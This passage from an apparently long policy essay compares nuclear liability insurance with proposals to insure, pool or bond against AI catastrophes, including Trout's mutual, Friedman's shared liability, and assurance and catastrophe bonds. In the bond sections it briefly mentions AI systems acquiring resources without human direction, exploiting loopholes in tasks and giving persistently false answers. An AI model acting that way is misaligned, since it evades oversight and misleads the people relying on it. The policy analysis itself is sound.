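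In *Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*, Hanson (2021), then the NRC's chairman, approved the draft report to Congress, which recommended only modest changes. In 2024 Congress extended the NRC's authority to bring new reactors into the scheme until the end of 2065.

### Did insurers make reactors safer?

Insurers do inspect nuclear plants. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes engineers who visit plants, gather information for setting premiums and recommend ways to make losses rarer and smaller. The insurance broker Willis Towers Watson says in its podcast *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026) that confidence in a project's design, site and insurability determines whether it goes ahead. Both companies earn money from nuclear insurance, and neither source measures an effect on accidents.

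Inspectors have also concentrated on the claims the pool was most likely to pay. By 1980 the pool saw workers' routine exposure to radiation as an increasingly realistic source of losses, according to *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980). Its engineers inspected plants with that risk in mind. These inspections may well have protected workers, but preventing a meltdown is a different task.

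The premiums give operators little reason to improve safety. The pool adjusts them for a reactor's operating record, but size and location matter most, and underwriters rely mainly on judgment because they have so few claims to study. A 50% surcharge on the average premium would cost a one-reactor site only about $550,000 a year, while a large reactor sells hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of electricity a year. Operators also get part of their premiums back after ten years, but the refund depends on claims across the whole industry. Fukushima did not change premiums, although the NRC responded to the accident by ordering American plants to install new instruments and many of them to improve their vents.

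A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), has more at stake in a meltdown because it covers damage to the plants themselves. NEIL is a mutual insurer owned by power companies. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the liability insurers paid. The NRC then began requiring owners to insure against such costs, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion per site. NEIL is currently the only insurer that sells this cover. NEIL's engineers work with members to prevent losses, according to AM Best, which rates insurers' finances. NEIL can demand a retrospective premium of ten times a member's annual premium, though it has never done so. To make sure members could pay, it requires an investment-grade credit rating or collateral.

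NEIL works alongside the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which power companies founded in December 1979 after a presidential commission on Three Mile Island urged the industry to set and police its own standards. INPO sends its own staff and engineers from other power companies to inspect and grade each plant. The grades are confidential, but the industry's chief executives hear them at a private meeting, and NEIL takes them into account when it sets premiums.

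Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributes the organization's influence mainly to pressure from fellow executives, who believed that another serious accident anywhere could ruin them all. The NRC's power to close a plant strengthened that pressure. Retrospective premiums give companies a similar but much weaker motive. If the chance of an accident large enough to use up the second layer were 1 in 1,000 a year across the whole fleet, the expected cost per reactor would be about $166,000 a year, far less than its owner would lose if it could no longer operate the reactor.

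Insurance, INPO and tighter regulation all expanded across the whole industry after Three Mile Island, so there are no similar uninsured American reactors to compare with the insured ones. The evidence supports a modest role for insurers. NEIL's premiums gave plants some financial reason to earn good INPO grades, and its engineers probably prevented some damage. But fear of the regulator and of an accident that would hurt the whole industry seems a better explanation for most of the change.

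### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares nuclear companies the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that the act has cost taxpayers almost nothing. The cap is still worth something to a reactor's owner, just as fire insurance is worth something in a year without a fire. Its value to the owner is roughly the expected harm above the cap.

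Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell made the first well-known estimate of the subsidy from the liability cap in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1990). They used what insurers charged for limited cover to infer what full cover would cost. They put the subsidy at about $60 million a year per reactor under the rules before 1982, and about $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988. In a 1998 comment, Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes kept the general approach but corrected the calculation, which cut the later figure to about $2.3 million.

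The tenfold difference is unsurprising, because both estimates extend prices for small losses to losses that no insurer has ever covered. Operators' risk studies, which Arceneaux and colleagues collected, suggest a still lower figure. In the study for the Fermi 2 reactor in Michigan, the worst accident causes $56.8 billion of economic damage off the site and has a chance of about 1 in 140,000 a year. About $40 billion of that damage is above today's cap, so the cap saves the owner roughly $0.3 million a year for that accident. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the cap would save the owner about $4 million a year, or about $18 million if the accident also caused $200 billion of damage. The subsidy's size therefore depends mostly on the probability of a disaster that has not happened in the United States.

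Removing the cap would not make operators pay for all of this harm either. Many would go bankrupt long before they had paid $50 billion, so the judgment-proof problem would limit what they paid even without a legal cap. The cap matters more in combination with the shared second layer, because the operator at fault might have been able to pay several billion dollars, but the act requires it to pay no more than $165.9 million for each reactor it owns.

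### Unlimited liability, and who paid for Fukushima

Japan, Germany and Switzerland set no legal ceiling on a nuclear operator's liability, but the sums they require operators to guarantee in advance are much smaller than the American total. In a 2020 comparison, the United States had $13.4 billion of private money available for an accident, against $2.8 billion in Germany, $1.1 billion in Japan and $1 billion in Switzerland. China, which was building reactors faster than any other country, had $48 million. The American figure was larger than those of the next ten countries combined. Of those ten, only Germany had anything like the American second layer.

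Even when an operator's liability is unlimited, it can pay damages beyond the guaranteed sum only up to what the company is worth. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had unlimited liability. Estimates of the damage vary with what they include. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Arceneaux and colleagues use a figure above $200 billion, which also counts replacement electricity and harm to reputation. In December 2023 Japan's government put the cost of compensation, decontamination and decommissioning at ¥23.4 trillion, about $160 billion at the time.

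TEPCO could not have paid such sums and stayed in business. Within months of the accident, the government created an institution to finance compensation, backed at first by ¥5 trillion ($60 billion) in special government bonds. TEPCO had to accept unlimited liability, and in 2012 the state took control of the company. Other Japanese nuclear companies must also contribute, so Japan in effect set up its own system of retrospective premiums after the accident, with the state advancing the cash. TEPCO and the other companies are repaying the money over decades, partly from customers' electricity bills.

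The Congressional Research Service calculates that an American accident involving three reactors at one site would have a liability cap of about $47.8 billion, because each reactor's release would trigger its own round of retrospective premiums. That is over 40 times what Japan had required TEPCO to guarantee, but far less than Fukushima cost. Japanese victims could keep claiming against TEPCO, with the state supplying the money, whereas Americans would have to wait for Congress to decide whether to pay damages above the cap.

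## The case for pooling AI liability among developers

Several writers want AI developers to share the cost of a catastrophe, as American reactor owners do for nuclear accidents. They disagree about when developers should pay and how much of the harm the pool should cover. Some would have developers pay in advance for cover from a single insurer, preferably one they own together. Another would wait until after a disaster, then bill the other developers for whatever the responsible one could not pay.

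### Liability on the nuclear model

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a special rule for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. A legislature could define them by the size of the loss, the technical failure, the threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

Only the developer would be liable to outsiders. Its liability would be strict, but it could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the event or failed to limit the damage. Trout would cap this liability and require the developer to insure against it.

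He chooses the developer because it can usually reduce the risk most cheaply, and because users can do less to reduce it the more a system acts on its own. The drawback is that a bank that deployed a model recklessly would owe the victims of a catastrophe nothing, like the nuclear supplier with the faulty valve.

In this version, Trout expects insurers to pool their capital because none could offer enough cover alone. The resulting monopoly could pay for safety research without competing insurers profiting from the results. To stop it from overcharging, he suggests regulating premiums or encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer.

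### What the cap gives away

Trout thinks that a cap far above about $200 billion would lead developers to scale back their work rather than take more care. He offers no estimate to support this, and a cap at $200 billion could itself reduce care. In the earlier worked example, a precaution is worth $2.5 billion a year to society, but under that cap it would be worth at most $1 billion a year to the developer and its insurer. If it cost $2 billion a year, they would turn it down even though its benefit to society exceeds its cost.

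The cap matters for a company like Alphabet, whose market value is in the trillions, but not for a developer with $50 billion, which could not pay $200 billion anyway. Trout answers that a cap well above what developers can pay, with insurance behind it, still improves on a limit set by bankruptcy. That holds only if the insurance exists, and Trout later estimated that one company can buy at most $20 billion of coverage.

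He also argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap on liability. But an insurer's exposure ends at the policy limit, so insurers need the cap only if the law makes developers insure their whole liability. Weil's plan avoids prohibitive premiums by leaving liability unlimited but requiring developers to insure only part of it.

### Why Trout wants a single insurer

In December 2025 Trout based his case for a single insurer on competitive pressures, which he thinks matter more than insolvency. Competition gives developers a reason to fix faults that customers notice, such as chatbots inventing facts, but little reason to prevent a rare catastrophe. Start-ups that are losing money may fear falling behind more than an unlikely lawsuit. He cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to give safety research more priority, and OpenAI's decision to disband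 its team working on how to control superhuman systems. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show how much safety research would be enough.

Safety research also costs a lot up front, and rivals can copy the results. An insurer covering all the developers would capture more of the benefit than any single developer could. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, compares this with fire insurance. Fireproofing one house also protects the neighbors, and a company that insures the whole neighborhood gains from all of that protection.

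Developers also share a reputation, so a disaster at one could bring a backlash against them all. Yet each can leave the others to be careful. If many well-meaning developers decide independently whether a system is safe to release, the one that most underestimates the danger is still likely to release it first. Trout adds that start-up founders tend to be overconfident, and that developers may expect the government to rescue an industry it considers vital.

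Trout concedes that premiums alone, even if accurately priced, would leave developers with the same trade-offs as they compete for customers. He expects safety to improve through the insurer's other work, such as funding research, enforcing safety rules and refusing cover. Even then, he predicts a minimum standard of safety rather than the ideal level.

### A narrow requirement for a few developers

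He therefore rejects a broad, shallow requirement, under which many developers and users of AI would carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete to sell this cover, learn from claims as they arrived, and exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest technology companies would use their captive insurers.

Trout would instead require the few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. The policies could not exclude attacks with weapons of mass destruction or the failure of critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a high financial rating and could not be a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it covers. A captive does what its parent wants, so it would not restrain a parent that was racing its rivals or neglecting the industry's reputation.

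Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover at 6% to 10% of the policy limit a year. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. He wants the government to use that shortage to encourage developers to form a mutual. If the developers refused, the government would threaten to make insurance companies form a joint underwriting association, a pool that offers cover the ordinary market won't. The association would probably charge more than a mutual and spend less on preventing losses.

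At the rates insurers quoted, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. If five developers each paid $150 million a year into a mutual, it would take nearly three years to collect enough for one full claim, even with no expenses. The mutual would therefore need starting capital, reinsurance or the right to demand more from members after a loss.

A policy of this size also gives the insurer little financial reason to insist on costly precautions, as the worked example showed. The case for this requirement depends almost entirely on the insurer's rules and research, which depend on how its members choose to run it.

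### A mutual that sets standards

Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool their safety research. They argue that courts are slow and that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong. A mutual would have a reason to investigate accidents because it would have to pay for future ones.

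All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance. The company links its insurance to its own audit standard, and AI products that pass could get better terms, according to Fortune (2025). More demand for AI insurance would probably help the company, even if a developer-owned mutual sold the catastrophe cover. Trout completed his 2025 research before joining the company and without its funding, according to a note in his 2026 article.

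Mutuals have a good record. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes the mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged building in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. Trout finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers successfully policing their customers involve mutuals. A mutual's members own it, so they gain directly when losses fall, and they know their own trade. He suggests that AI developers could lend engineers to their mutual, as nuclear companies do. He also sees a mutual as the nearest practical thing to letting competing developers vote on one another's conduct, because members elect the board.

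### Making rivals pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that frontier developers pay only after a catastrophe happens. The developer at fault would pay what it could, and the other frontier developers would together owe the rest. Friedman models this on state guaranty associations, through which solvent insurers pay the policyholders of insurers that have failed. Riskier developers would owe larger shares, under a formula that might use computing power, model size and revenue from AI.

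Suppose five developers have the assets below, and Firm A, the $50 billion developer from the worked example, causes $500 billion of harm. All the figures are invented.

| Firm | Assets | Share of the unpaid $450 billion | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (at fault) | $50 billion | – | $50 billion |
| B | $400 billion | 40% | $180 billion |
| C | $300 billion | 30% | $135 billion |
| D | $200 billion | 20% | $90 billion |
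| E | $100 billion | 10% | $45 billion |

Victims receive $500 billion instead of $50 billion, provided the other four can turn enough of their assets into cash. The four also have a financial reason to care how A behaves. The $1 billion precaution still saves A only $0.25 billion a year, but it saves the others $2.25 billion between them. Together they would gain by paying for it or by pressing A to take it. None of them would pay for it alone, since even B saves only $0.9 billion. They would have to agree on how to split the cost, and each would prefer that the others pay.

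Even with pooling, a disaster as costly as COVID-19, at $16 trillion, would bankrupt all five firms, and their combined $1.05 trillion would pay for less than 7% of the harm. And if the law did not hold A liable, the others would owe nothing, as Friedman acknowledges.

Under the proposal in *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025), developers would buy compulsory private insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would back reinsurance for extreme losses. Frequent claims would give the pool useful experience. But taxpayers would back the extreme losses, which Friedman assigns to rival developers, so a developer would have little financial reason to worry about a competitor's worst accident. The government could charge developers according to their risk, as *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes for disasters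 that no private insurer will cover.

### Does sharing make each developer less careful?

Under Friedman's simplest rule, pooling liability need not weaken a developer's incentive to prevent harm, because the developer at fault loses everything it has whether or not others pay the rest of the damages. Under the Price-Anderson Act, by contrast, the company at fault pays no more per reactor than any other company.

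But Friedman doubts that a developer should always have to go bankrupt before the others share its liability. The failing developer might be close to a safety breakthrough, or a less scrupulous company might acquire its staff and technology. He therefore considers other triggers, including a fixed sum. A low trigger would weaken the incentives of the richest developers most. If B risked causing the same disaster and sharing began at $20 billion, halving the risk would cut B's own expected liability by $0.1 billion a year, compared with $2 billion if all its assets were at stake. B would no longer have a financial reason to buy the $1 billion precaution.

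Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the developer at fault must repay. That would restore much of the incentive to take precautions, provided the developer survived and earned enough to repay them. He also relies on charging riskier developers larger shares, but this would restore less of the incentive, because computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure how big a developer is. A developer that spent $1 billion on better containment would owe the same share as before. The formula would have to include evidence of precautions, which someone would have to inspect.

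He argues that any remaining carelessness would give rivals more reason to intervene. That's plausible if rivals can see what a careless developer is doing and have some power to stop it.

### Would rivals police one another or close ranks?

Developers would need to know about one another's test results, security and training plans to judge the risk they were sharing, and these are commercial secrets. American power companies in 1979 mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by sharing information. But direct competitors do sometimes insure each other. Friedman (2025), in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, points to the mutuals that many of the largest American law firms have formed. Shipowners' mutuals cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. An AI mutual could employ its own inspectors and keep their findings from other members, although the members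 would then have to trust the mutual's judgment.

The nuclear industry provides evidence both for and against pooling. Trout recounts that when a company didn't heed warnings from INPO, the power companies' safety body, INPO shared them with the company's board and the NRC, which led to the removal of the chief executive and chief operating officer. Few outside auditors could have done that, but INPO needed a regulator to turn to. After the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. Trout reports that other plant owners then pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly.

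Pooling liability could strengthen that second impulse. Firm B would want A to be careful before an accident. But after one, B would stand to lose $180 billion if a court held A liable, so it would have a powerful reason to help A fight the victims' claims.

A single insurer could also hold safety standards down if developers were liable only for negligence. Courts often judge whether a company took enough care by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so an insurer covering the whole industry might save money by discouraging any developer from improving on current practice. This is one reason Trout prefers strict liability.

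It is also unclear whether the prospect of a bill after an accident makes companies monitor one another beforehand. The blogger Aashish Reddy thinks the nuclear industry's retrospective premiums did this and were part of the reason INPO was created. Trout replies, in effect, that reactor owners had been subject to those premiums since 1975 but built no effective self-policing body until after Three Mile Island. The dates support Trout, but each owner then risked only $5 million per reactor. A developer facing a bill for tens of billions would have a far stronger motive, so the nuclear record is weak evidence about whether Friedman's version would work.

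### Competition law

Rivals that agree on safety practices could face an antitrust suit. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive the "rule of reason", under which American courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. He would still add an exemption to the law to remove doubt. Trout expects a well-designed insurance requirement to protect developers when they cooperate on safety.

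Legislators would have to decide how far such protection extends. Shared tests for dangerous capabilities should be fairly easy to defend. An agreement to delay a new model is harder to defend, because it may reduce risk but also spare every member the cost of competing.

If the law made cover compulsory and the mutual was the only seller, the mutual could shut a newcomer out of the market by refusing it a policy, or achieve much the same with a very high premium. Some of the people deciding might work for the newcomer's competitors. An exemption would therefore need to come with outside review of refusals and prices, and the reviewers would need some of the technical judgment that these plans are meant to leave to the industry.

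### Developers outside the pool

Any pool needs a rule about who must join. Friedman criticizes safety rules that apply only to models above a fixed size, because new designs may make smaller models dangerous. A membership rule based on model size would have the same problem. A developer just below the threshold would avoid paying for its own cover and for a share of other developers' losses. If it caused a catastrophe, either its victims would get only what it could pay, or the pool's members would have to pay for a company they had no right to inspect.

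A country could require foreign developers to join the pool before selling there, much as Weil suggests for proof of insurance, and could ask for a deposit in case they didn't pay a bill. This would give the country leverage over companies that want its customers, but much less over a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights. Members would then be paying into the pool while competing with a free model whose developer owed the pool nothing.

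## The case for bonds posted in advance

An assurance bond sets money aside before a disaster, whereas insurance and pooling both depend on someone paying afterwards. The company deposits a sum equal to the largest plausible harm from its activity, and gets the money back as it shows that the harm has not occurred and will not occur. Ecological economists developed the idea between 1989 and 1992 for pollutants and technologies whose effects nobody could yet predict. They hoped bonds would also push companies to find out how dangerous their activities were.

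### Pricing a danger without precedent

Car insurers can set premiums from a long record of accidents. Costanza and Cornwell (1992), in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, distinguish this kind of risk, which has a known probability, from "true uncertainty", such as the danger of living near a dump for a newly invented chemical. Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, asked who would look for the harm in such a case. A company launching something new has little reason to check whether it could cause a disaster like thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects, if nobody charges the company for that possibility.

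Perrings's bond has two parts. For the familiar aspects of an activity, the authority estimates the expected damage, as an insurer would. For the aspects without precedent, it counts the full damage from the worst outcome that would not greatly surprise it. Suppose a plant's familiar hazards have a 10% chance of causing $100 million of damage, and its new process might cause $2 billion. In the simplest version, the bond is $10 million plus $2 billion, or $2.01 billion. The authority revises the figure as knowledge improves.

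*A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposes a general scheme. A company would pay ordinary charges for the damage it was known to cause. It would also deposit a sum equal to the current best estimate of the largest damage it might cause in future. It would get the deposit back "if and only if" it could prove that the damage had not happened or would not happen. Otherwise the money would be used to repair the environment and compensate the injured. Costanza and Cornwell proposed refunding the deposit in stages, as evidence showed that the worst case was smaller than feared, with a quasi-judicial body to settle disputes.

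### How the burden of proof moves

Scientific uncertainty protects a company when victims have to prove harm in court, but under an assurance bond it costs the company money until it is resolved. Unlike a strict precautionary rule, the bond lets the company go ahead without first proving that its product is safe. The company also gets its money back if the fears turn out to be mistaken, which it would not under a tax.

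Costanza and Cornwell also think that early payment matters in itself. They cite experiments in which the timing of information about a cost influenced people more than the expected size of the cost. A company that would change a decision because of a deposit due this year may not change it because of a possible lawsuit ten years away.

Requiring a bond doesn't shift the whole burden of proof to the developer. In *Ecologic*, a proposal to use assurance bonds for nanotechnology, Kysar (2010) points out that an official must first decide which disasters are plausible enough to count. If the law demands strong evidence at that stage, much of the burden returns to the government. American environmental rules require agencies to consider unlikely catastrophes, provided that the analysis is supported by credible science and not based on "pure conjecture". According to Kysar, observers think this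 guidance has discouraged agencies from examining extreme possibilities. Because the worst AI disasters have no precedent, a similar test could decide most of the argument over AI before any developer had to prove anything.

Some scholars would set bonds below the cost of the worst case, since fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation already encourages companies to take care. Kysar replies that setting a lower amount assumes officials know enough to calculate it. He wants companies to start with bonds based on the worst case because that gives them a reason to produce the missing knowledge.

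### What a $10 billion deposit costs

Suppose a company must deposit $10 billion as a bond. The account pays the company 4% a year, but the company's capital costs 12%, so the deposit costs it $0.8 billion a year. Evidence that halved the required bond would save it $0.4 billion a year, which gives it good reason to pay for research that might produce that evidence. Perrings's rule is that a company will keep spending until another dollar of research is expected to save only a dollar on the bond.

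Perrings's own version costs the company more, because the authority keeps the interest and spends it on public research. The company would bear the full $1.2 billion a year, and public researchers would receive $0.4 billion. Perrings expected company-funded research to understate the harm. A public research fund that grows with the feared damage would provide some check on that bias.

The bond can also delay an activity. If a new product would earn $0.5 billion a year before the cost of the bond, the company can afford a deposit of at most $6.25 billion. If the required deposit were $10 billion, the company would have to keep testing until the evidence justified a lower figure, or give up. Perrings compares the company to a job-seeker who keeps looking until offered an acceptable wage.

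Costanza and Cornwell call the average cost of a deposit "minimal" because the money earns interest, but that seems unlikely for a company with much better uses for its capital. The $0.8 billion figure may be somewhat too high, since investors should accept a lower return on money held in safe assets, but they would also want compensation for the chance of losing the deposit.

For a very unlikely disaster, a deposit costs far more than insurance. For the developer in the earlier worked example, insurance against the full $500 billion of harm would cost $5 billion a year. A $500 billion deposit would cost $40 billion a year in lost returns alone, whether the yearly chance of disaster were 1% or one in a million. Someone who trusts even a rough estimate of the probability should therefore prefer insurance. The argument for the bond is strongest when nobody can estimate the probability even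 roughly, because any insurance premium would then be a guess.

Counting the worst case in full also limits what the developer gains from being careful. Its $1 billion precaution would halve the chance of disaster but leave the worst case at $500 billion, so the required deposit would stay the same. The developer would be less likely to lose the deposit, but to get money back it would have to show that the disaster would be smaller or could not happen at all.

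### Tied-up cash and reluctant refunds

Labor economists had already studied a similar arrangement, in which a worker posts a bond and loses it if caught shirking. Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991), in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, used that work to identify three obstacles to environmental bonds: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions.

Moral hazard can affect whoever holds the bond. An employer who keeps forfeited bonds can profit by accusing an honest worker. A regulator holding $10 billion faces a similar temptation, especially if the interest pays for its research, as Perrings proposed. Even if the regulator keeps none of the money, its officials have a reason to delay refunds, since the public would blame them for a refund shortly before a disaster but would hardly notice one five years late. Costanza and Cornwell's proposals for a tribunal and an independent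 agency to administer the bonds would help.

A company may have a worthwhile project but too little cash for the deposit. Costanza and Cornwell accept that bonds would favor large businesses and call this "exactly the desired effect", because a company that cannot bear the cost of its risks should not pass them to the public. Small companies could post a bond jointly or choose safer work. Kysar suggests that companies could borrow against the deposit, although a lender would discount collateral that might be lost in a disaster.

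A company could instead pay a surety to guarantee the sum. In construction, this usually costs 1% to 5% of the bond, according to Costanza and Cornwell. A builder can usually repay its surety, but if an AI developer worth $50 billion lost a $500 billion bond, the surety would bear most of the loss, so it would have to study the danger as an insurer does. Kysar hopes that this would push companies to do research, but he notes that sureties may demand heavy collateral or refuse outright when harm could take decades to appear. He regards a refusal as powerful evidence that the possible harm is large compared with the benefits. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, since a surety may refuse simply because it cannot tell how large the harm is.

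The terms of a bond are also hard to write. A bond for a new technology cannot list every kind of damage, just as an employment contract cannot list every way of shirking. Terms that cover any serious harm give the regulator wide discretion over when to keep the money, but terms that list particular harms may not let it keep the deposit after an unforeseen disaster. Even where damage was predictable, as in mining, regulators have often set bonds below the cost of cleaning up the site.

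### A bond for a frontier AI model

Nobody appears to have worked out an assurance bond for frontier AI. The closest precedent for a new and widely used technology is *Size Matters* (Lin 2007), which proposed bonds for products containing free nanomaterials, particles so small that they may behave differently in the body from larger pieces of the same substance. According to Technology Law Source's review of *Size Matters* (2007), each manufacturer or distributor would post a dated bond every year to cover damage that might arise from that year's operations, and the US Environmental Protection Agency would set the amount.

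*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a bond for companies that deploy AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. A company would lose money from its bond when someone verifies that its agent caused harm. As long as the agent stays within its authorized limits, the company would owe no more than the bond, so victims would bear any harm above that amount. An assurance bond, by contrast, is supposed to cover the worst case.

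Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost $16 trillion. If the worst plausible AI disaster cost as much, a developer that deposited the full amount would lose about $1.3 trillion a year in returns. No developer could post such a bond, so requiring one would work as a ban, at least until the developer could show that a disaster on that scale was not plausible.

A smaller bond would let development continue but would do less to change how developers behave. If the $50 billion developer moved $10 billion of its own money into the account, it would still have only $50 billion to lose. Victims would have a better chance of collecting the $10 billion, but the developer would still not buy the $1 billion precaution. It would do that only with $200 billion at stake. Raising another $150 billion for a deposit would cost the developer $12 billion a year, while the precaution's net benefit to society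 is $1.5 billion a year. The larger bond might also encourage other precautions and would pay victims, but it would be an expensive way to do both.

It can be harder to establish that an AI developer should forfeit its bond than that a mine operator should. Pollution from a mine usually stays close enough for inspectors to trace it, but a cyberattack on a power grid might involve human criminals and several companies' models. A developer that runs its model on its own computers could use its records to show that the attackers did not use it, but one that has published the model's weights has no such records. If that developer had to prove its model wasn't used, it might lose the bond for crimes it had nothing to do with. If victims had to prove the model was used, they would rarely succeed.

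The law could instead make developers forfeit part of the bond for a failure of control, such as the theft of a model's weights. Investigators could often confirm such a failure faster than they could trace a disaster to one model, and the penalty would come before anyone was hurt. This rule would also give developers a strong reason to hide thefts, so the forfeited share would have to be modest and the penalty for concealment much larger.

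A developer can retire a model that runs only on its own computers. The regulator could then hold the deposit for a few more years before releasing it, in case earlier use had caused harm that nobody had noticed. Lin's yearly bonds would suit this arrangement, but if a developer posted a separate $10 billion bond each year and the regulator held each for five years, the developer would soon have $50 billion tied up, at a cost of $4 billion a year.

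There is no clear date for returning a bond on published or stolen weights, because people can go on copying and using them indefinitely. Several years without a disaster would be little evidence that the risk of a rare one is low, and new software might make an old model more dangerous than it was at release. A deposit that is never returned works like a tax. At a 12% cost of capital, paying $0.8 billion a year forever is equivalent to paying about $6.7 billion at once. That might be a reasonable price for publishing a dangerous model, but a permanent deposit would give the developer no reason to investigate the danger afterwards.

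The developer could argue for a refund on the grounds that newer models had made its old one irrelevant, since an attacker would no longer choose it. Even if that were true, it would be an awkward reason for a refund, because a developer could get its money back by publishing a more dangerous model. The new model would at least need its own bond. Kysar describes an alternative in which an industry-funded pool eventually replaces the bonds and the government later takes over responsibility. This would free the developer's money without anyone having shown that the model was safe.

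A developer seeking a refund would probably submit something like a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular deployment of a system would be safe enough. This would be easier to produce than proof that a disaster will never happen. But a safety case covers only a particular deployment, while users of published weights can use them however they like. And "safe enough" usually means that the risk is acceptably low, which does not rule out the worst case. A workable AI bond would probably have to shrink as the estimated probability of disaster fell, so it would depend on the same estimates as an insurance premium.

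A tribunal would also have to judge the developer's evidence. The developer could release a system without permission, but it would need the tribunal's approval to recover its money. Assurance bonds require more technical skill from the government than Weil's insurance plan does, because the tribunal would have to study individual models.

### AI catastrophe bonds

The catastrophe bonds that AI Frontiers proposes put investors' money at risk instead of the developer's. A separate legal entity holds the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return, called a coupon, for taking the risk. If no disaster happens before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

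The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year. They would want that 2% back, plus a reward for taking an uncertain risk, which the proposal puts at four to six times the expected loss. The coupon is therefore:

- at the low end, 2% + (4 × 2%) = 10%
- at the high end, 2% + (6 × 2%) = 14%

Past catastrophe bonds, mostly for natural disasters, have paid investors roughly two to five times the expected loss. If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support about $350 million of collateral at an annual rate of 14%, or $500 million at 10%. According to AI Frontiers, the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if governments required coverage and investors gained confidence.

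These bonds would cost more than the 6% to 10% a year that insurers quoted to Trout for catastrophe cover, but the collateral would already be in the account. Investors may also demand a high price because an AI disaster, unlike most hurricanes, would probably hurt technology stocks, so they would lose money on the bonds and the stocks at once. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology companies.

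The proposal would reward safety by tying each developer's coupon to a Catastrophic Risk Index based on independent assessments of its safety practices. The effect would be small at first, since the difference between a 10% and a 14% coupon on $100 million of cover is $4 million a year. Developers would also have to disclose information and accept outside audits to attract investors, and this may matter more than the saving.

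### Choosing the trigger

The trigger is the event that releases the collateral. AI Frontiers compares three kinds, including court judgments and parametric triggers. A court judgment against the developer is accurate, but victims and investors might wait years for it. A parametric trigger is a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without human direction. It pays quickly, but a system might cross the threshold without hurting anyone, or cause a disaster without crossing it.

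An index trigger pays when losses attributed to AI across the industry pass a set level. Nobody has to decide which company was responsible, although someone must still decide which losses to attribute to AI. The trigger also makes one developer's bond pay for another's mistakes, which weakens each developer's incentive to be careful. AI Frontiers suggests a combination in which a technical failure would move money into escrow and a court would later confirm who was liable. That would secure the money early, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

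A related proposal for AI risk bonds would have each developer write its own trigger before selling the bond. The bonds are meant for unpredictable behavior by current AI systems, such as exploiting loopholes in a task or persistently giving false answers where accuracy matters. Independent auditors would assess the developer and its trigger. Supporters argue that regulators cannot list every possible failure in advance. They also expect investors to demand higher returns when a trigger is vague or too narrow.

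Investors might well dislike a vague trigger, because they could not tell when they would lose their money, but they should welcome a narrow one. They lose only if the trigger occurs, so the less it covers, the safer their investment and the lower the return they need. A developer could therefore cut its costs by choosing a trigger that was very unlikely to occur. Auditors might object, but investors would have little reason to listen unless the law set a minimum standard for triggers to protect victims.

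### Who has to make the case?

A developer gets an assurance bond back only by proving that it should be returned. The money in a catastrophe bond or an AI risk bond goes back to investors unless someone establishes that the trigger has occurred. After a suspected disaster, those seeking compensation would therefore have to prove their claim, and the investors would have a strong incentive to dispute it. A clear parametric trigger would make the claim much easier to prove.

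Before a disaster, a developer using either kind of investor bond has to persuade people who could lose money. But a developer that finds the price too high can go without, unless the law makes cover a condition of operating. AI Frontiers raises the possibility of such a mandate for catastrophe bonds. The developer would then have to satisfy investors before it could proceed, much as Weil would make it satisfy an insurer. However, it would have to satisfy them only about the chance of the defined trigger, and only for the amount of the bond.

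## The case that insurance will not make AI safer

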